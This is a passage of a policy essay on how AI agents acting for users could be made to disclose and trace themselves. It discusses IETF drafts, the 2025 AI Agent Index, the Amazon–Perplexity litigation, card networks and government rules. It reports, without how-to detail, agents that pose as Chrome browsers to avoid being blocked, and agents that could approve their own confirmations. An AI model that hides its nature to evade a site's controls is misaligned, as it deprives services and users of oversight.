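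One group wants a much fuller record. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on holding agents accountable when they work across many organisations. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let an auditor reconstruct every step from the user's intention to the final action, including each time one agent delegated work to another. In the case of the forty plane tickets, such a record could show whether the mistake began with Mara, her agent or a sub-agent.

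In May, one participant in the discussion of the *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* objected that the proposal seemed to overlap with the work of existing groups, including OAuth. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, although a session on the subject took place in San Francisco. A complete trail from intention to action would also contain the information that worries Flanagan.

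Web Bot Auth is far narrower, as Meunier and Major exclude human users, permissions and delegation from its scope. A site can't treat a second signature that covers the first as proof that one agent authorised the other. The narrow scope protects users' privacy and has made the protocol easy to adopt, but a site can't use it to trace a sub-agent to its parent.

A third approach checks authority and leaves out identity where possible. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft, would let an agent pass on some or all of its permission to a sub-agent, but never more than it had. If Mara allows her agent to spend €300 on travel, the agent could let a sub-agent spend €200 on a flight. The airline would need to verify the chain of permissions. Flanagan notes that establishing an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require naming the person who granted it.

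That would work well for Mara's ticket, where the main danger is that an agent exceeds its instructions. It would not help a pensioner who gets a scam call, because the scammer has given the agent full permission to make the call and every check of its authority would pass. The pensioner could get redress only if the call carried an identifier that led to the scammer.

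## Who can require agents to identify themselves, and how many do

At the end of 2025, 21 of 30 widely used AI agents had no documented practice of telling people or websites by default that they were AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found that developers had published both a stable user-agent string (the name a program gives when it requests a web page) and a list of network addresses for only seven agents. Websites need the addresses because anyone can copy the name. One agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six used Chrome-like names and home or local addresses, which made their requests look like a person's.

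Even the published names, addresses and signatures don't show which instance sent a request, or for whom.

### How the Index counted

Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for agents and found 95 candidates. They kept an agent if it could pursue complex goals with little oversight, required no programming skills to use, and had a large audience or a major company behind it. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent, and another researcher reviewed every entry.

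The AI Agent Index is based on public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

An agent may therefore disclose that it is an AI even if its documentation doesn't say so. Documentation can also make an agent look more open than it is. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes names for two of its programs, but Staufer and colleagues note that Cloudflare found undeclared crawlers using generic names to avoid blocks. Researchers could get firmer numbers by sending each agent to a website they control and recording what it sends.

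The Index also counts each product once, however many people use it. Thirteen of the 30 products are platforms that businesses use to build their own agents, and these platforms generally leave disclosure to the business. The Index excludes agents that people program themselves from basic tools.

Some of this has changed since the 31 December 2025 cut-off. Google now signs some of its agent's requests, and card networks have built signatures into their agent programmes. But Amazon says that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself while browsing.

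### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has tried harder than most shops to make agents identify themselves. Its terms of service require them to. Its longest dispute is with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's logged-in Amazon account.

The two companies had clashed before. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had once shopped through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which made returns difficult for customers. Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store unless the companies reached terms. Amazon noticed Comet's agent there in August 2025.

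Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity refused to identify the agent's activity openly. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law.

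Amazon argues that a company that buys things for other people should say so and accept the shop's decision on whether to deal with it, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also told the court that Perplexity's agents endangered customers' data and strained Amazon's advertising systems, because Amazon has to identify automated traffic before billing advertisers.

Perplexity answers that an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). By this argument, if Mara may log in and buy a suitcase, she may use software to do it. In its appeal, Perplexity also argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let internet platforms use criminal statutes to block competing software that their users had chosen to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026).

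On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet out of its store during the case. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". The CFAA requires a loss of at least $5,000. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon's response cost more than that, including staff time spent building tools to block Comet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect.

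### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. It first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does so, which includes people and companies but not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as calling Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

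When a user asks for a product, Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* contrasts this with Facebook's earlier case against Power Ventures, a company whose own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

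The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it included the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best price or product for its user.

The decision is narrow. It concerns Amazon's chance of winning under two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and leaves contract and tort claims open. The court might also treat an agent differently if the agent had more autonomy or if its developer's servers contacted the website directly. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused, and the ruling still stood as of 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

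The legal distinction between agents that work through the user's computer and agents that run on the developer's servers could discourage identification. A developer can easily sign requests that leave its own servers from known addresses, but Cooley warns that this kind of agent carries more legal risk. An agent that works through the user's computer has more legal protection and is harder for a website to detect. Muse runs on Meta's servers, so Meta might not be able to use Perplexity's defence.

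The case is about disclosure and control more than traceability. Amazon already knows which customer's account the assistant is using, but it isn't told that software is doing the shopping and lacks the power to refuse it.

### What a shop can do through contracts and blocking

The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which also relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

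A shop's contract is with its customers, so the simplest way to enforce it is against them. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts at first, then changed its mind, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The piece argues that acting against users may be more legally appropriate because principals are liable for their agents' conduct. But a shop that suspends customers loses their business. To win a contract case against the agent's developer, the shop would normally have to show that the developer had accepted the terms itself. Otherwise it could try a related claim, for instance that the developer had induced customers to break their contracts.

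Contract terms could also create legal risks for ordinary people. In a comment about the ruling under McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face serious legal exposure if they failed to check whether each site they visited allowed them in. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a website owner who has clearly refused access, and he sees no easy answer.

A shop can block an agent without going to court, but it has to recognise the agent first. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* reported that Amazon had started blocking "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information from a website. This was easy for Amazon because OpenAI's software identifies itself. The same rule would not block an agent that passes itself off as Chrome.

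Suppose, for illustration, that 30 out of 100 shops refuse every agent that identifies itself, and that 10 can detect and refuse an agent that doesn't. An agent can then buy from 90 shops if it hides what it is, but only 70 if it identifies itself. Developers will start to identify their agents if shops make doing so an advantage, for example by letting identified agents check out quickly and slowing down other traffic that looks automated.

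Amazon is asking agents to identify themselves and also asking for the right to refuse them when they do. A legislator could separate the two by requiring identification for certain actions and limiting the grounds on which a service may refuse an identified agent. Limiting refusals would be a heavy restriction on a clothing shop, but it is easier to justify for banks, phone companies and public services, which people can't easily do without.

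### What card networks can do

Visa and Mastercard can reward identification. They already have contracts with banks, and through them with shops, in most countries. Their rules could make a registered agent's payments less likely to fail, or decide who loses money when a customer disputes a purchase.

Online card payments already work in a similar way. When the buyer's bank has authenticated a payment, liability for fraud generally moves from the shop to the bank, which gives shops a reason to request authentication even where no law requires it. If card networks applied the same rule to agents, a shop would not bear the loss when a principal denied making a purchase, as long as the order came from a registered agent with proof of the principal's permission.

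The weak point is the ordinary checkout page. If Mara's agent types her card number into it, the shop and the card network may both assume she did it herself.

### What governments require now

Governments can impose a duty on every deployer and service provider under their jurisdiction. General AI laws mostly require disclosure. Rules that require more tend to cover a single industry, as India's rule on order tags does.

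Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that develop AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It plausibly covers Mara's email to the guesthouse, because a person reads it, but it wouldn't cover a ticket order that only the airline's computer receives. It also doesn't require the email to name Mara or her deployer.

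China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry labels, including hidden data in files that gives the name or code of the company providing the service. An investigator could use that data to identify the company. But the rules apply to content such as text, images and audio, so they don't help trace a payment or a request for computing power.

US law goes further for phone calls. Callers who use an artificial or prerecorded voice must say at the beginning who is responsible for the call, and the FCC confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers don't have to prove who they are, so a scammer can give a false name, and investigators still have to trace the call through the phone companies.

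Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to an accountable party, such as a user or a department. This is close to a traceable identifier, but the framework is voluntary. It is also written for organisations that deploy agents, and they can follow the advice internally without showing an identifier to anyone outside.

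In the US, NIST started an initiative in February 2026 on standards for AI agents, including how agents should prove who they are and what they have permission to do. NIST's standards are voluntary, but lawmakers can make them binding by referring to them in law, much as the US policy on synthetic DNA requires suppliers to use screeners that NIST has verified. A law on agents could require identifiers for certain actions and leave the format to NIST, which could update it without new legislation.

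### Limiting the action instead

A legal duty to identify agents doesn't help a shop recognise one that ignores the duty, and an agent in Mara's own browser may look exactly like her. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is acting. Loosemore also recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo the action, no matter who seems to be acting.

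If the airline limits online orders to nine tickets, the order for forty fails whether an agent or a person made the mistake. If the agent chooses the wrong date, Mara can notice from a confirmation request on her phone before she pays or from the receipt afterwards, and a free cancellation period lets her correct the error. An identifier would only have helped the airline find out whose agent made the mistake, which it could already tell from the booking.

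These limits also protect privacy better, because the airline doesn't need to know which deployer Mara uses or keep any new record that other companies could combine with their own. The airline can also introduce the limits without waiting for a standard, a registry or the cooperation of agent developers.

Confirmation works only if the agent can't answer the request itself. Mara's agent may be able to read her email, so a code sent there wouldn't prove that she approved the action. A prompt in her bank's app that requires her fingerprint would be safer. She might stop reading the prompts if she got thirty a day, so services should save them for unusual or irreversible actions.

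Caps cause trouble for honest customers with unusual needs, such as a teacher who wants forty tickets. They are also weak when each service sets its own, because a hijacked agent that can spend up to €300 at each of fifty shops can spend €15,000 in total. A single limit at Mara's bank would stop it much sooner.

The bigger limitation is that caps, confirmations and receipts mostly protect principals from their own agents. Like checks on an agent's authority, they do nothing when the principal causes the harm, as in a scam call or an order for dangerous DNA. Victims then need an identifier that investigators can trace.

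Even for ordinary services, Loosemore is cautious about how far the approach will go. Early payment schemes suggest that it can work, but benefits, healthcare and housing are different. Some of the pressure on public services also comes from the number of requests. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. People had chosen to send those objections, so they would presumably have confirmed them if asked. With identifiers, the municipality could count how many came through the platform, but it would still have to answer them.

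### People who run their own agents

Mandatory identifiers would be hardest on people who run an agent on their own computer, because they have no deployer to supply one. A hobbyist can set up Web Bot Auth in an afternoon, since it requires little more than a web address and a pair of keys. Getting services to accept an identifier from someone they have never heard of is harder. Amazon's earlier arrangement with Perplexity would have allowed agents into the store once the companies agreed on terms, which Meta or Google can negotiate but a student with an open model can't.

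Large platforms may also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Agents that go straight to a product may skip the advertisements. This is a reason not to let a shop alone decide which identifiers are good enough, though Amazon's security concerns may still be valid. The Ninth Circuit also considered competition when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

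For many actions, agents that people run themselves don't need a separate traceable identifier. If Mara ran her own agent and it logged in to her airline account, the airline would already know who was responsible, because she would be both principal and deployer. The agent could just disclose that it was software. Websites could also let unidentified agents read public pages at a modest speed, which would protect small sites without excluding anyone.

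Calls to strangers are harder, because the recipient has no account to check. A phone company could issue an identifier to any customer whose identity it has verified, on the same terms whether the customer uses a large deployer's agent or their own. Scammers would try to get identifiers by paying people to lend their names. The phone company could limit new identifiers to a few calls a day and raise the limit over time if nobody complained. That would inconvenience honest newcomers for a few weeks but make each borrowed name much less useful to a scammer.
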